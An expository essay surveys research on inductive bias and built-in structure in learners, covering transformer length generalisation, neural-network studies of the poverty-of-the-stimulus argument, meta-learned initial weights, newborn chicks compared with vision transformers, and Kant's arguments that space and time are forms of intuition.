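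One can change the architecture instead. RASP-L doesn't allow loops, because an ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) describes a transformer that applies the same layers repeatedly, with more repetitions for longer problems. The looped transformer extended addition, parity and copying to longer inputs better than ordinary transformers did. This improvement also required a change to the training data, which had to include the number of steps each problem needed.

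A related language, C-RASP, has made the theory more exact. Its programs count how many earlier positions meet some condition and then compare the counts. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) identifies exactly which regular tasks such programs can solve and gives an efficient procedure for checking any given task.

Two of their examples look almost the same. In one, valid strings consist of the blocks "ab" and "bbaa" in any order, and in the other the blocks are "ab" and "aabb". Transformers generalise to longer strings in the first but not in the second.

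Counting shows why. In the first language, the network has to distinguish the positions after "b" and after "bba", because a different letter must come next. The block has one more b than a at both positions, but the network can keep a second tally. This tally goes up by one when a "b" brings the surplus of b's to two, and down by one when an "a" brings the surplus back to zero. It is 0 after "b" and 1 after "bba", and it returns to 0 at the end of every block.

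The second language is difficult because "a" is hard to tell from "aab". The matching tally would go up when an "a" brings the surplus of a's to two and down when a "b" brings it back to zero. But the "b" in the short block "ab" also brings the surplus to zero, so every "ab" lowers the tally by one, and repeated blocks lower it without limit. By the criterion of Yang and colleagues, no other system of counts will work either. A recurrent network would not have this difficulty, because it needs only four states and an error state to follow these strings.

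To test the theory, Yang and colleagues trained transformers without positional codes on strings of up to 50 letters from 125 regular languages, then tested them on strings of up to 500. Accuracy stayed close to perfect for languages that C-RASP can express, but dropped soon after the trained length for the others. The researchers chose the settings that worked best on the longest strings and plotted the best of up to five successful runs, so the successes show what a transformer can learn rather than what it usually learns. The failures are more convincing because they occurred despite this selection.

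### Limits on what training can guarantee

Even when a transformer can express the right rule, it may not have enough training data to find it. According to *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026), the guarantees for C-RASP assume an idealised process in which transformers train on longer and longer inputs and eventually settle on one algorithm. An engineer can't use these guarantees to determine whether training strings of 50 letters are long enough.

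*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that no algorithm can learn every transformer that generalises to all lengths, and that for one restricted class, any algorithm must train on exponentially long strings. In experiments, performance has always declined at some length, whether networks were trained on 50 letters and tested on 150 or trained on 40 and tested on 500. A larger model or data set doesn't necessarily help, but longer training strings may, because two rules can agree on every string of up to 50 letters and differ on one of 51.

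## Can a network without built-in grammar learn grammar from text?

An old argument about how children learn language also concerns rules that agree on every familiar example but differ on new ones. To turn "The boy is happy" into a question, an English speaker moves "is" to the front. A child who hears many such questions could conclude that the first "is" moves, or that the "is" of the main clause moves. The two rules give different results for "The boy who is smiling is happy". Moving the first "is" gives the ungrammatical "Is the boy who smiling is happy?", while moving the main clause's "is" gives the correct "Is the boy who is smiling happy?" The first rule is linear, meaning that it depends only on word order, while the second is hierarchical, meaning that it depends on how words group into phrases.

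Since the 1960s, the linguist Noam Chomsky has argued that children rarely hear the questions that would decide between these rules, yet all learn the hierarchical one. He concluded that people have an innate bias towards hierarchical rules. Linguists call this the argument from the poverty of the stimulus.

*A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for both premises. A 2002 estimate put the deciding sentences at less than 0.1 percent of speech to children, while the paper's own count was 0.22 percent. In a 1987 experiment, children aged about three to four and a half got 38 percent of such questions right, and older children, up to almost six, got 80 percent. Even the younger children's errors mostly fitted a hierarchical rule, as in "Is the boy who is smiling is happy?"

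Every learner needs some inductive bias, but Chomsky claims that learning grammar requires one specific to language. His opponents reply that a general learner could use indirect evidence, meaning other kinds of sentences that reveal how English groups words into phrases. Researchers can test this with neural networks because they know what they built in and control every sentence in the training data.

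### Withholding the deciding questions

McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, trained networks on a simplified English with a vocabulary of 75 words. A network read a statement and either repeated it or turned it into a question. All the training questions fitted both rules. The test used statements like the one about the smiling boy, and the first word of the network's question showed which rule it had followed.

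In a second task, networks put sentences into the present tense. In "My zebra by the yaks swam", the verb should become "swims" to agree with "zebra", but a network that matches the verb to the nearest noun will produce "swim". The table shows how often networks followed the hierarchical rule (median of 100 runs). A tree-shaped network combines the words of each phrase first, then combines phrases into larger ones.

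| Network | Questions | Verbs |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 1% | 4% |
| Recurrent, with brackets marking the phrases | 35% | 0% |
| Tree-shaped, with wrong phrases | 5% | 7% |
| Tree-shaped, with correct phrases | 99% | 94% |

Some other recurrent networks did well on questions, including one that followed the hierarchical rule 78 percent of the time, but all of them failed on verbs. Only the tree-shaped network with correct phrases succeeded at both. It could also learn the linear rules when the training examples clearly required them, so its structure only biased it toward hierarchical rules.

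McCoy and colleagues took this as evidence that learning grammar as people do may require built-in syntactic structure. But they had also supplied the correct phrases for every sentence, which nobody does for a child. A network designed to work out the phrases for itself scored only 5 percent on each task. (They suggest that children might get this information from intonation or meaning.)

Ordinary transformers later learned the hierarchical rule without any such help. Earlier researchers had stopped training once a network did well on new sentences of familiar kinds. Murty, Sharma and colleagues trained far beyond that point in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (2023). In networks with the best number of layers, accuracy rose from below 40 percent to nearly 90 on the questions that test for the rule, and from below 50 percent to nearly 80 on verbs. Very shallow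 and very deep networks seldom learned the rule.

The training objective also affects whether a network learns hierarchical rules. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) compared five objectives on up to five tasks. Only language modelling, in which the network predicts every word of the statement as well as the question, led to hierarchical rules on all the tasks. Networks trained this way averaged about 75 percent on English questions, and some runs reached 100 percent. The best average with any other objective was 60 percent. A recurrent network also learned the hierarchical rule under language modelling, but not when it had to predict only the question.

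Ahuja and colleagues explain this by a simplicity bias. A network that must predict whole sentences needs a grammar that covers all of them, and a grammar with phrases can be simpler overall, even though moving the first "is" may be the simpler rule for questions alone. To test this, they wrote hierarchical and linear grammars for a verb task and scored each on simplicity and fit to the data. Transformers tended to generalise hierarchically when the hierarchical grammar scored higher, but did not in a case where the linear grammar scored higher.

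The effect of the data is clearest in *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024). The standard training set for the question task includes statements that the network only has to repeat. Some have centre embedding, meaning a clause between the subject and its verb, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". The researchers kept the questions the same and varied these statements. Without centre embedding, the network failed to learn the hierarchical rule in all 50 runs, even when the data included statements with a clause at the end. When all the statements had centre embedding, the networks strongly favoured the hierarchical rule.

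This is likely because a network can predict most verbs from the preceding word, unless a clause separates the verb from its subject. Networks also memorised sentence structures when the statements contained fewer than five of them, but reliably adopted the hierarchical rule when there were at least 50. When the data mixed the two kinds of statement, some runs settled on the hierarchical rule and others on the linear one, although they differed only in their random starting point.

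These experiments show that a network can learn a hierarchical rule without built-in grammar, but not that the right sentences are enough for every network. McCoy and colleagues' recurrent networks were also trained to repeat centre-embedded statements, and most still learned the linear rule. They received each whole statement before repeating it, so the task probably required them to learn less about its structure than predicting it word by word would have.

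### Training on speech to children

Miniature languages may contain much clearer clues than children get. In *How poor is the stimulus?*, Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023) therefore trained transformers and LSTMs to predict the next word in transcripts of what adults said to young American children, about 9.6 million words in all. They then gave the models six possible questions for statements such as "The dog who has seen a boy did try".

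The networks most often preferred "Has the dog who has seen a boy try?", which takes its first word from the wrong clause. LSTMs chose one of the two fully hierarchical options 26 percent of the time and transformers 27 percent, below the 33 percent expected by chance. In a second experiment, the networks trained on 10,870 real statement-question pairs. They almost always chose the right first word for new pairs of the same kind, but when the linear and hierarchical rules gave different results, they mostly followed the linear rule.

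These networks also learned by language modelling, so the objective can't explain why they failed where Ahuja and colleagues' succeeded. The data are a more likely reason, because sentences in the transcripts average five words, which leaves little room for centre embedding. Yedetore and colleagues think the results favour a built-in hierarchical bias in people, but they point out that children also hear intonation and can often see what a speaker is talking about.

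### Removing a construction from the text

Indirect evidence seems to work better in larger collections of adult text. Researchers test this by deleting every example of a construction and checking whether a model trained on the remaining text still learns it. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (2024), Misra and Mahowald did this with phrases such as "a beautiful five days", which are odd because "a" normally goes with a singular noun. The models still learned the pattern, helped by related constructions. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) applies the method more widely and reports that the deletions had little effect on models' ability to tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences.

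Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, looked for sentences that help a model learn a grammatical construction without being examples of it. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they estimated how much every sentence in a Wikipedia corpus had contributed to a model's preference for the grammatical form. They set aside direct examples, deleted the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences and retrained the model. Accuracy fell by a median of about 12 points more than when they deleted random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The influential sentences often shared part of the construction's structure, and deleting those for one phenomenon hardly affected accuracy on most others.

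This is good evidence that models transfer grammatical knowledge between constructions, but there are limits. *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) tested models with invented words. According to the summary in *Under the Influence* (2026), the models learned how to use a new word from direct examples, such as one where the word is followed by "loves herself", but not from indirect ones. In addition, most deletion studies test only whether a model extends a pattern. Children must also learn where a pattern stops, usually without being corrected.

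### Impossible languages

Chomsky also objects that language models learn too much. Linguists call a language impossible if it has rules of a kind that no human language seems to use, such as placing a word by counting positions. In a 2023 newspaper essay, Chomsky and two co-authors described language models as "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". If so, models couldn't help explain why human languages have the rules they do.

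Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* by training a small transformer, GPT-2, on each of several altered versions of an English corpus. Some versions shuffled the words of each sentence, at random or by a fixed scheme, and others reversed all or part of it. The subtlest change moved the verb's ending four words to the right, so that "He cleans his very messy bookshelf" became "He clean his very messy bookshelf -s".

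They measured perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next word. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Models trained on unaltered or nearly unaltered text had the lowest perplexity throughout training, and those trained on randomly shuffled text had the highest. Reversing the text raised perplexity much less than shuffling it, and moving the verb ending hardly changed it. The model learned to expect the ending four words later, though less confidently than in its normal place.

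Kallini and colleagues attribute the preference to information locality, the tendency for words that help predict each other to appear close together. If they are right, the model has a general bias that happens to suit language. Their results refute the claim that models learn every language equally well. But they tested only one architecture and one natural language, and critics have questioned what the comparison shows.

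- *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) repeated the test with other natural languages and found no stable boundary. Each language was about as easy to learn as its own impossible variants, and models often did better on the variants.
- *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) calls the ranking of impossible languages arbitrary, because no linguistic theory says that one is more impossible than another.
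- Hunter, in a 2025 reply that *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (2025) cites, objects that none of the comparisons involved a rule based on phrases. Placing an ending directly after the verb is a rule about word order too.
- *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) argues that success on even some impossible languages rules models out as accounts of human learning.

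Two of Kallini's co-authors, Futrell and Mahowald, replied in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026). They point to a 2003 experiment in which people learned an impossible variant of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real language. Chomsky's supporters cite the same experiment because the real and impossible rules engaged different parts of the brain. If both readings are right, people can learn impossible rules but don't process them as language, and ease of learning is a poor test of whether a language is possible. Futrell and Mahowald also set aside the question of whether models pass or fail, and argue instead that models show the biases needed for language can be weaker and more general than Chomsky supposed. The cross-linguistic results don't refute that argument, but they undermine the idea that a model's preferences mark the limits of human language.

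### As many words as a child hears

Large language models train on trillions of words, while a child hears fewer than 100 million by the age of five. Even if such a model learned perfect grammar, that wouldn't show that a child's experience is enough to learn it. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, therefore limits training to 10 million or 100 million words. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) announced a new track that adds Dutch and Chinese to English.

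Models can learn a good deal of grammar from a small amount of text. Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain (2025) found in *BabyLM's First Constructions* that models from the BabyLM challenge distinguish even some constructions that look the same on the surface. But the type of text seems to matter. In *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026), models trained on the recorded speech around individual children scored about 58 and 52 percent on two grammar tests, where guessing gives 50.

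Yang and colleagues tested Chomsky's argument most directly. They assembled text resembling what children hear, about three quarters of it transcribed speech, and removed the direct evidence for four phenomena. The first is the question rule. The second is binding, which links "herself" to "the girl" in "The boy said the girl likes herself". The third is islands, phrases that a question word can't be moved out of, which is why "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" is wrong. The fourth is that "Who do you want to laugh?" can't become "Who do you wanna laugh?" The table shows how often transformers preferred the grammatical sentence of a pair.

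| Phenomenon | 10 million words, no direct evidence | 50 million words, no direct evidence | 100 million words, nothing removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 55.7% | 53.8% | 51.9% |
| Binding | 52.8% | 65.1% | 73.1% |
| Islands | 68.2% | 72.2% | 81.5% |
| "Wanna" | 77.7% | 84.9% | 92.1% |

Yang and colleagues stress that every figure in the first column is above chance, which challenges the claim that the input is too poor for a learner without innate grammar. This challenge is fair for islands, but the evidence is very weak for questions, Chomsky's own example. A simple model that only counts sequences of up to five words scored 60.7 percent on questions when trained on the same 10 million words, and the transformer got no better with more text. Restoring the direct evidence at its natural rate also had no consistent effect.

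Children improve much faster than models. Their scores on binding rise from 57.5 percent at about age four to 89.4 percent at six, although their tests differ too much from the models' for an exact comparison. Models catch up when trained on far more text. GPT-2, which has the same architecture but was trained on 40 gigabytes of text, scored 78.7 percent on questions, and the much larger GPT-5.4 scored above 90 percent on every part of the test.

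The gap suggests that children bring something to the task that these networks lack, but it doesn't show that this is innate grammar. Yang and colleagues tried adding three biases to a transformer trained on 10 million words: early practice on nested brackets, a memory that started short and gradually lengthened, and attention guided by the grammatical structure of each sentence. All three tended to raise scores on general grammar tests, but the gains on the four phenomena were smaller and less consistent. Guided attention helped most with questions and binding, while combining bracket practice with the short memory helped with islands. Children may also learn from what they see, but blind children learn language too, so sight can't be essential.

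## Can built-in structure itself come from earlier data?

Children may need less text than networks because they have a better starting point. A network's starting point includes its initial weights, which are part of its built-in structure. Most of the networks described so far started from random weights. In meta-learning, a program instead learns the initial weights from many earlier tasks, so that the network can learn a new task of the same kind from a few examples.

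### Learning where to start

Meta-learning uses two loops. The inner loop briefly trains a copy of the network on a few examples of one task, then tests it on other examples of the same task. The outer loop uses gradient descent to adjust the original network's initial weights so that a copy trained in the same way would have a smaller test error. The copy is then discarded, and the process repeats with another task.

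In a version called Meta-SGD, the outer loop also learns a step size for each weight. Its goal is to

minimise over θ and α: the average over tasks of L_test(θ′), where θ′ = θ − α · ∇L_train(θ).

Here θ stands for the initial weights, α for the step sizes, and θ′ for the weights after one step. ∇L_train(θ) is the slope of the loss on the task's training examples with respect to each weight, and L_test(θ′) is the loss on the task's test examples after that step.

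If a network multiplies its input by a single weight w, the input is 1 and the step size is fixed at 0.1, one step closes a fifth of the gap between w and the correct value. Suppose half the tasks need a weight of 9 and half need 11. Starting at 0 leaves a gap of 7.2 or 8.8 after one step, while starting at 10 leaves a gap of 0.8, so the outer loop settles on 10. But for a task that needs a weight of −20, starting at 10 leaves a gap of 24 after one step, while starting at 0 leaves a gap of 16.

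McCoy, Grant and colleagues (2020), in *Universal linguistic inductive biases via meta-learning*, applied the method to 20,000 artificial languages with different rules for syllables. For example, a language whose syllables can't end in a consonant might turn "kep" into "ke-pa" or shorten it to "ke". After 100 examples of a new language, a recurrent network with learned initial weights got 98.8 percent of new words right, compared with 6.5 percent for the same network with random initial weights. Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, report that the network needs roughly 20,000 examples if it starts from random weights. Learned initial weights reduce the number of examples needed only for the new language, since learning them took 200 examples from each of the 20,000 earlier languages, or four million in all.

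The learned weights also contained knowledge that the new language's examples did not supply. The network did well on words made entirely of sounds missing from those examples, because the same sounds had been vowels in every language of the outer loop. But its accuracy was only 59 percent on words with six sounds, which were longer than any in the outer loop.

### The same bias in different architectures

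Bencomo and colleagues tested whether learned initial weights could give very different architectures the same inductive bias. They meta-trained 430 models of various sizes on three kinds of task. The models were multilayer perceptrons, convolutional networks, LSTMs and transformers.

In the first task, a network had to learn a concept such as "small and striped" from a few labelled objects. In the second, it had to sort handwritten characters from unfamiliar alphabets into 20 classes after seeing five examples of each. Guessing would score 5 percent. The table compares 200 steps of ordinary training from random weights with one step from learned weights. The concept results are for five examples shown as images.

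| Architecture | Concepts, random start | Concepts, learned start | Characters, random start | Characters, learned start | Characters, start learned from ancient alphabets only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | 63.5% | 82.3% | 28.5% | 75.3% | 60.1% |
| Convolutional | 71.7% | 84.2% | 73.6% | 94.9% | 89.8% |
| LSTM | 71.5% | 84.9% | 8.3% | 26.0% | 10.7% |
| Transformer | 71.6% | 85.8% | 11.9% | 89.6% | 55.4% |

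On concepts, learned initial weights narrowed the gap between the best and worst architectures from 8.2 points to 3.5. This was entirely because the perceptron gained on the other three, which had been almost equal from the start. Five examples often fit several concepts, so all four may also have been close to the best possible score.

The results on characters are more mixed. The transformer's accuracy rose from 12 to 90 percent, which shows that changing only the initial weights can make a large difference. But the LSTM reached only 26 percent, and the gap between the best and worst architectures grew slightly. The convolutional network also lost the least accuracy when the outer loop used only ancient alphabets, which Bencomo and colleagues attribute to its equivariance.

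In the third task, modular arithmetic, a network was given noisy examples of the remainders when numbers from 0 to 99 are divided by a fixed number, and had to learn the rule. When the outer loop used odd divisors up to 39 and the test used even ones up to 40, the mean squared error was between 0.8 and 2.5 for all the architectures. After ten steps of ordinary training, it was between 4.7 and 35.4.

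When the outer loop used divisors up to 20 and the test used 21 to 40, every architecture failed, with errors above 50. Even with a noisy example for every number from 0 to 99, networks with learned initial weights did worse than networks that took one ordinary step from random weights. The LSTM that Bencomo and colleagues examined produced curves like those for the smaller divisors, although the examples clearly followed a different pattern. Training on the examples for more than one step might have corrected this bias.

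Bencomo and colleagues conclude that architecture is a weak constraint compared with initial weights, except when a network must generalise far beyond the tasks of the outer loop. The results on concepts support this, as do the results on characters, except for the LSTM. However, the outer loop also learned the step sizes, so the initial weights may not fully explain these results.

### Putting a chosen bias into a network

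Lake and Baroni's later success with new combinations of words, in 2023, also came from meta-learning. They trained a transformer on many related tasks, which served as the outer loop.

In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) tried to give a network a bias they had specified exactly. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every hypothesis, and updates these probabilities as data come in. McCoy and Griffiths wrote a prior over artificial languages that favoured those with short definitions. They drew 25,000 languages from it and used them in the outer loop of an LSTM's meta-training.

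The resulting network learned 56 new languages from almost as few examples as an earlier Bayesian program, while an ordinary LSTM needed about ten times as many as the program. The network took at most two and a half minutes per language, and the program took up to seven days. On 8.5 million words of speech to children, more than the program could handle, the learned initial weights lowered perplexity only from 19.75 to 19.67. They helped more when there was less text. A small network trained on 1/32 of the words had a perplexity of 51.2 with the learned weights and 57.4 without them.

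Later work casts doubt on whether the network had acquired the intended prior. Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, compared an outer loop that favoured simple languages with one that favoured complex ones, and found no real difference in how well the networks then learned. An outer loop with a single language could help as much as one with 5,000 if that language required something like counting. They conclude that the outer loop gives the network useful mechanisms, such as a counter, rather than a preference for simplicity. They did not look for the counter inside the network, so the evidence for it is indirect.

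*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) tested McCoy and Griffiths's network on longer strings. In one language, every string has some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. After 1,000 examples with at most 16 a's, the network scored perfectly on the 25 most common strings, but it predicted the end of the string correctly only up to 38 a's. With 100,000 examples, it reached only 45. The network generalised to more than twice the trained length but had apparently learned an approximate count, whereas the Bayesian program learned the exact rule, which works at any length. The paper adds that Lake and Baroni's method also tends to fail on longer strings.

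They also found that the network's predictions for new strings got worse if training continued beyond the 6 to 15 passes that McCoy and Griffiths had used. Much of the useful bias came from starting with good initial weights and stopping before training had changed them much, whereas a true prior would keep its influence however long training lasted.

### Pretraining as an outer loop

Pretraining has a similar effect on a larger scale. A network first learns from a large, general data set, and its final weights become the initial weights for training on something narrower. The structure it learned from data in the first stage is then built in for the second. TimesFM, for instance, tended to forecast waves before it received any points from the sine or the polynomial.

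Pretraining trains a network to do well on the first data set, while meta-learning trains it to learn quickly afterwards. When McCoy and Griffiths pretrained a network on their 25,000 languages combined into one data set, it did substantially worse than with meta-learning. But pretraining can still pass on quite abstract structure. Goodale and colleagues cite studies in which pretraining on music helped networks learn natural language.

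Pretraining can also contain an inner learning loop that nobody designed. *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence* (2020) describes networks that learn a new task through changes in their internal activity while their weights stay fixed. In-context learning in large language models fits this description. Each prompt is a small task, and pretraining is the outer loop that made the model good at such tasks.

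Whether something counts as data or as built-in structure depends on the stage of training being studied. Pretrained weights are part of the built-in structure for a company that adapts an existing language model, but they are a result of the data for the developer who pretrained it. Within any one stage the distinction is still clear, and researchers can vary the data while holding the initial weights fixed, or the reverse.

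### Newborn chicks and vision transformers

For animals, evolution acts as an outer loop, an idea that the zoologist Konrad Lorenz used to reinterpret Kant. Natural selection favours genes that build brains well suited to learning what the animal needs. The comparison to an outer loop is loose, because genes also shape the senses, the body and the overall layout of the brain. Researchers have to control everything a newborn sees to find out how much it brings to learning.

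In a study published in 2013, Wood hatched chicks in darkness and raised each one alone in a chamber where the only object was a virtual one on a screen, turning back and forth through 60 degrees. In the second week, the chicks saw this object from new angles on one wall and an unfamiliar object on the opposite wall. They spent more time near the familiar object, even when the unfamiliar object's image was closer to what they had seen before.

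This looks like strong evidence for innate knowledge of objects. *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2023) tested whether a general learner could do the same. It rebuilt the chambers in a video game engine and recorded 80,000 images from the viewpoint of a moving, simulated chick. It then trained vision transformers on these images without labels, using a contrastive loss like CLIP's that made their internal representations more similar for images recorded less than about a third of a second apart. The transformers recognised the object from new angles as well as the chicks did, or better. Convolutional networks trained with the same kind of loss did 7.3 percent better than the transformers.

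In *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024) measured how much of convolutional networks' performance came from their architecture. With random weights, a 10-layer network scored 60.1 percent and a 34-layer network scored 76.1 percent, where guessing would score 50 percent. Under the most successful training method, the smaller network gained 28.8 points and the larger one only 4.2, so the smaller one scored higher after training. Built-in structure and learning could partly replace each other. Untrained transformers, by contrast, scored about the same at every size.

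These scores depended on help that the chicks did not get. After training each network, the researchers froze it and added a simple classifier, which learned from labelled images of both objects, usually from 11 of the 12 ranges of angles. *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, a 2023 paper that sets the chick task as a challenge for machines, rules out labels and rewards. Pandey and colleagues therefore also tested, without labels, how accurately each network could reconstruct each object from its internal description. The convolutional network and three of the four transformers reconstructed the familiar object better than the unfamiliar one, but the largest transformer showed no reliable difference.

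Another difference is that the networks learned from prerecorded images, while chicks choose where to go and what to look at. The number of images also can't be matched exactly to a chick's experience, although Pandey and colleagues estimate that 80,000 images correspond to only about four hours of a chick's life. The researchers also chose the loss, which relies on the assumption that images close together in time usually show the same thing.

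The experiments show that a learner without specific knowledge of objects can learn to recognise one from a chick's limited experience. They don't show that chicks learn this way, but some evidence suggests that chicks do use timing. According to the 2024 study, chicks raised with an object that moves too fast or too jerkily have trouble recognising it from new angles. The variety of views also matters, at least for networks. *Computational origins of shape perception* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2025) reports that transformers trained on simulated views of a single object began to group new objects by shape instead of colour, but not when the researchers restricted where the simulated animal could move or look.

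The same paper points out that both sides of the debate about innate knowledge accept that genes provide some prior. They disagree about whether this prior concerns specific things, such as objects and number, or is more general.

### The outer loop needs a bias too

The dispute remains even if initial weights can come from earlier tasks and brains from the evolutionary past, because not all built-in structure can be old data. The outer loop is itself a learner that turns a set of tasks into expectations about new tasks, so the no-free-lunch theorem applies to it too, and it needs its own inductive bias.

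Goodale and colleagues' experiments show the effect of this bias. They repeated their outer loop with GRUs, which are recurrent networks similar to LSTMs but unable to keep an unlimited count. The GRUs gained nothing from the tasks that had helped the LSTMs. A network could learn to keep such a count from the data only if its architecture allowed it. McCoy and Griffiths likewise found that their method worked less well with transformers than with LSTMs.

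The failure on large divisors is another form of the same problem. The outer loop's tasks had divisors up to 20, which fits both the assumption that divisors can be any size and the assumption that they stop at 20, and nothing in the data favoured the first. An engineer could add a third loop that learns how to run the outer loop, but the third loop would also need a bias.

Adding stages of learning can reduce the influence of data. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* describes Bayesian models in which each learner is taught only by the output of the one before. Over many generations, the effect of the original data disappears, and the languages that survive depend entirely on the learners' prior. Evolution and meta-learning can avoid this because each generation, or each pass through the outer loop, is exposed directly to the world or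 a new task, so experience can accumulate in the starting point.

For artificial networks, the regress ends with the engineer, who chooses the first architecture, the optimiser and the tasks. For animals, it presumably ends with early forms of life that reproduced and varied but had not learned anything. Some bias is necessary even at that point, though a weak one may be enough given a great deal of time and data. Natural selection can explain why the surviving biases suited past environments, but Hume's problem remains, because past success doesn't guarantee that they will suit new ones.

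## Are space and time supplied by the mind? Kant's argument and its critics

The dispute over what a learner brings to experience is much older than neural networks. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), Locke asked readers to imagine the mind as "white paper, void of all characters". He argued that all our ideas come from experience. The senses supply ideas such as yellow, cold and sweet, and the mind's observation of its own workings supplies ideas such as thinking and doubting.

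Leibniz replied in *New Essays on Human Understanding*, which appeared in 1765, almost fifty years after his death. He compared the mind to a block of marble whose veins already trace the figure of Hercules. The figure is in a sense innate, though a sculptor still has to work to bring it out. Leibniz thought innate ideas were likewise tendencies rather than finished thoughts.

Leibniz's main evidence was the existence of necessary truths. The senses show us only instances, and no number of instances proves that something must always be so. The Greeks and Romans saw day and night alternate within every 24 hours, but the rule fails near the North Pole. Proofs in arithmetic and geometry don't rest on instances, so he concluded that they rest on principles within us, even if we would never think of them without the senses.

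### Form and matter

In the introduction to the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781, revised in 1787), Immanuel Kant granted that "all our knowledge begins with experience" but denied that all of it comes from experience. He distinguished the matter of what we perceive, which is sensation such as colour or hardness, from its form, which is the order in which sensations appear to us, side by side or one after another. Kant argued that this order can't be another sensation, so the mind must supply it. He called space and time forms of intuition.

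An intuition in Kant's sense is not a hunch but a direct representation of a particular thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Views on Space and Time* (2009) gives the example of someone baking. An itch from flour on the nose is a mere sensation. Seeing something there, next to the bowl, is an intuition, and recognising it as flour takes a concept. (Kant thought the mind also supplies some basic concepts, the categories.)

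Kant illustrated the division with a subtraction. He started with the idea of a physical body and removed what thought contributes, such as substance and force, and what sensation contributes, such as hardness and colour. Size and shape remained. He held that these belong to an intuition we have a priori, meaning independently of any particular experience.

### Four arguments about space

Kant defended this view in a part of the book called the Transcendental Aesthetic, where "aesthetic" means the study of sensing.

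Kant began by arguing that to perceive two objects as outside me and beside each other, I must already represent them as being in different places, and so in space. This is a problem for Locke, who thought that we see distances between objects and add them together in thought until we have the idea of one vast space. The philosopher Daniel Warren, whose reading the Stanford Encyclopedia discusses, points out that not every comparison works this way. I can see that one lamp is brighter than another without placing both on a scale of brightness, but I arguably can't see them as a metre apart without placing both in space. The argument does show that the perceptions Locke started from already require us to represent space, but it doesn't rule out that infants learn to locate objects and to represent space at the same time.

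Kant also observed that we can think of empty space but can't represent there being no space. If we had learned about space from objects, it is hard to see why we can think away the objects but not the space. An empiricist can answer that we have never perceived an object outside space, so habit may have made the absence of space unimaginable.

Kant's argument may be aimed at Leibniz, who held that space is only the order of relations among objects. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Leibniz could imagine empty space. He objected that if space existed before objects, God would have had no reason to put the universe in one part of it rather than another.

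Kant then argued that our representation of space is an intuition rather than a concept, because there is only one space, and what we call several spaces are parts of it. We build the concept "human" from simpler ones, such as "rational" and "animate", which we can grasp separately. But we get the idea of a place by marking off a region of a space we already represent. One objection is that Kant may have confused the parts of space with the parts of our idea of it. Someone might build a concept of space from concepts such as infinity and magnitude, without using places.

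Kant's remaining argument starts from the claim that we represent space as infinite. A concept can have infinitely many kinds of thing under it, but it can't have infinitely many components, because a finite mind could never grasp them all. We represent space as containing infinitely many places, so our representation of space can't be a concept. Empiricists can deny that we represent space as infinite. Leibniz could have accepted a concept with infinitely many components, since he thought that God grasps such concepts.

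Kant gave parallel arguments for time. We couldn't notice that two events happen together, or one after the other, unless we already represented time, and particular times are parts of a single time. He added that change would be a contradiction without time, since a door can be both open and not open only at different times. A thought has no location but occurs at some time, so Kant concluded that everything we experience is in time and only outer things are in space.

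### The argument from geometry

Some statements are true because of what their concepts contain, as with "all bachelors are unmarried". Kant called these analytic and all others synthetic. He took geometry to be synthetic, and his example is that two straight lines can't enclose a space. He argued that no analysis of the concepts "straight line" and "two" yields this, and that one has to picture the lines to know it.

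If that picture came from experience, geometry would be a set of well-confirmed observations. We could say that nobody has yet found a space with more than three dimensions, but not that space must have three. Kant thought that the truths of geometry are necessary and that they apply to real objects. The one explanation he saw was that space is the form in which our minds receive objects. Every object we can ever perceive then has to fit that form, so we can work out the properties of space before we perceive anything in it.

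Kant makes a transcendental argument, reasoning that something must be true because knowledge or experience would otherwise be impossible. The argument is only as strong as its starting assumption that Euclid's geometry is certain knowledge about the space around us, an assumption hardly anyone doubted in 1781.

### Why Kant denied that things in themselves are in space

Kant drew a much stronger conclusion, that space and time are not features of things in themselves, meaning things as they are apart from our way of perceiving them. He argued that nobody could intuit a property of a thing before the thing exists, yet we have the intuition of space before we meet any object. He also held that space would vanish if there were no minds like ours.

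Kant held that everything we can perceive outside ourselves really is in space, so space is not an illusion, and physics can describe it. People ordinarily call a rainbow an appearance and the rain the real thing. Kant accepted this distinction in physics, but added that the raindrops, their round shape and the space they fall through are appearances too.

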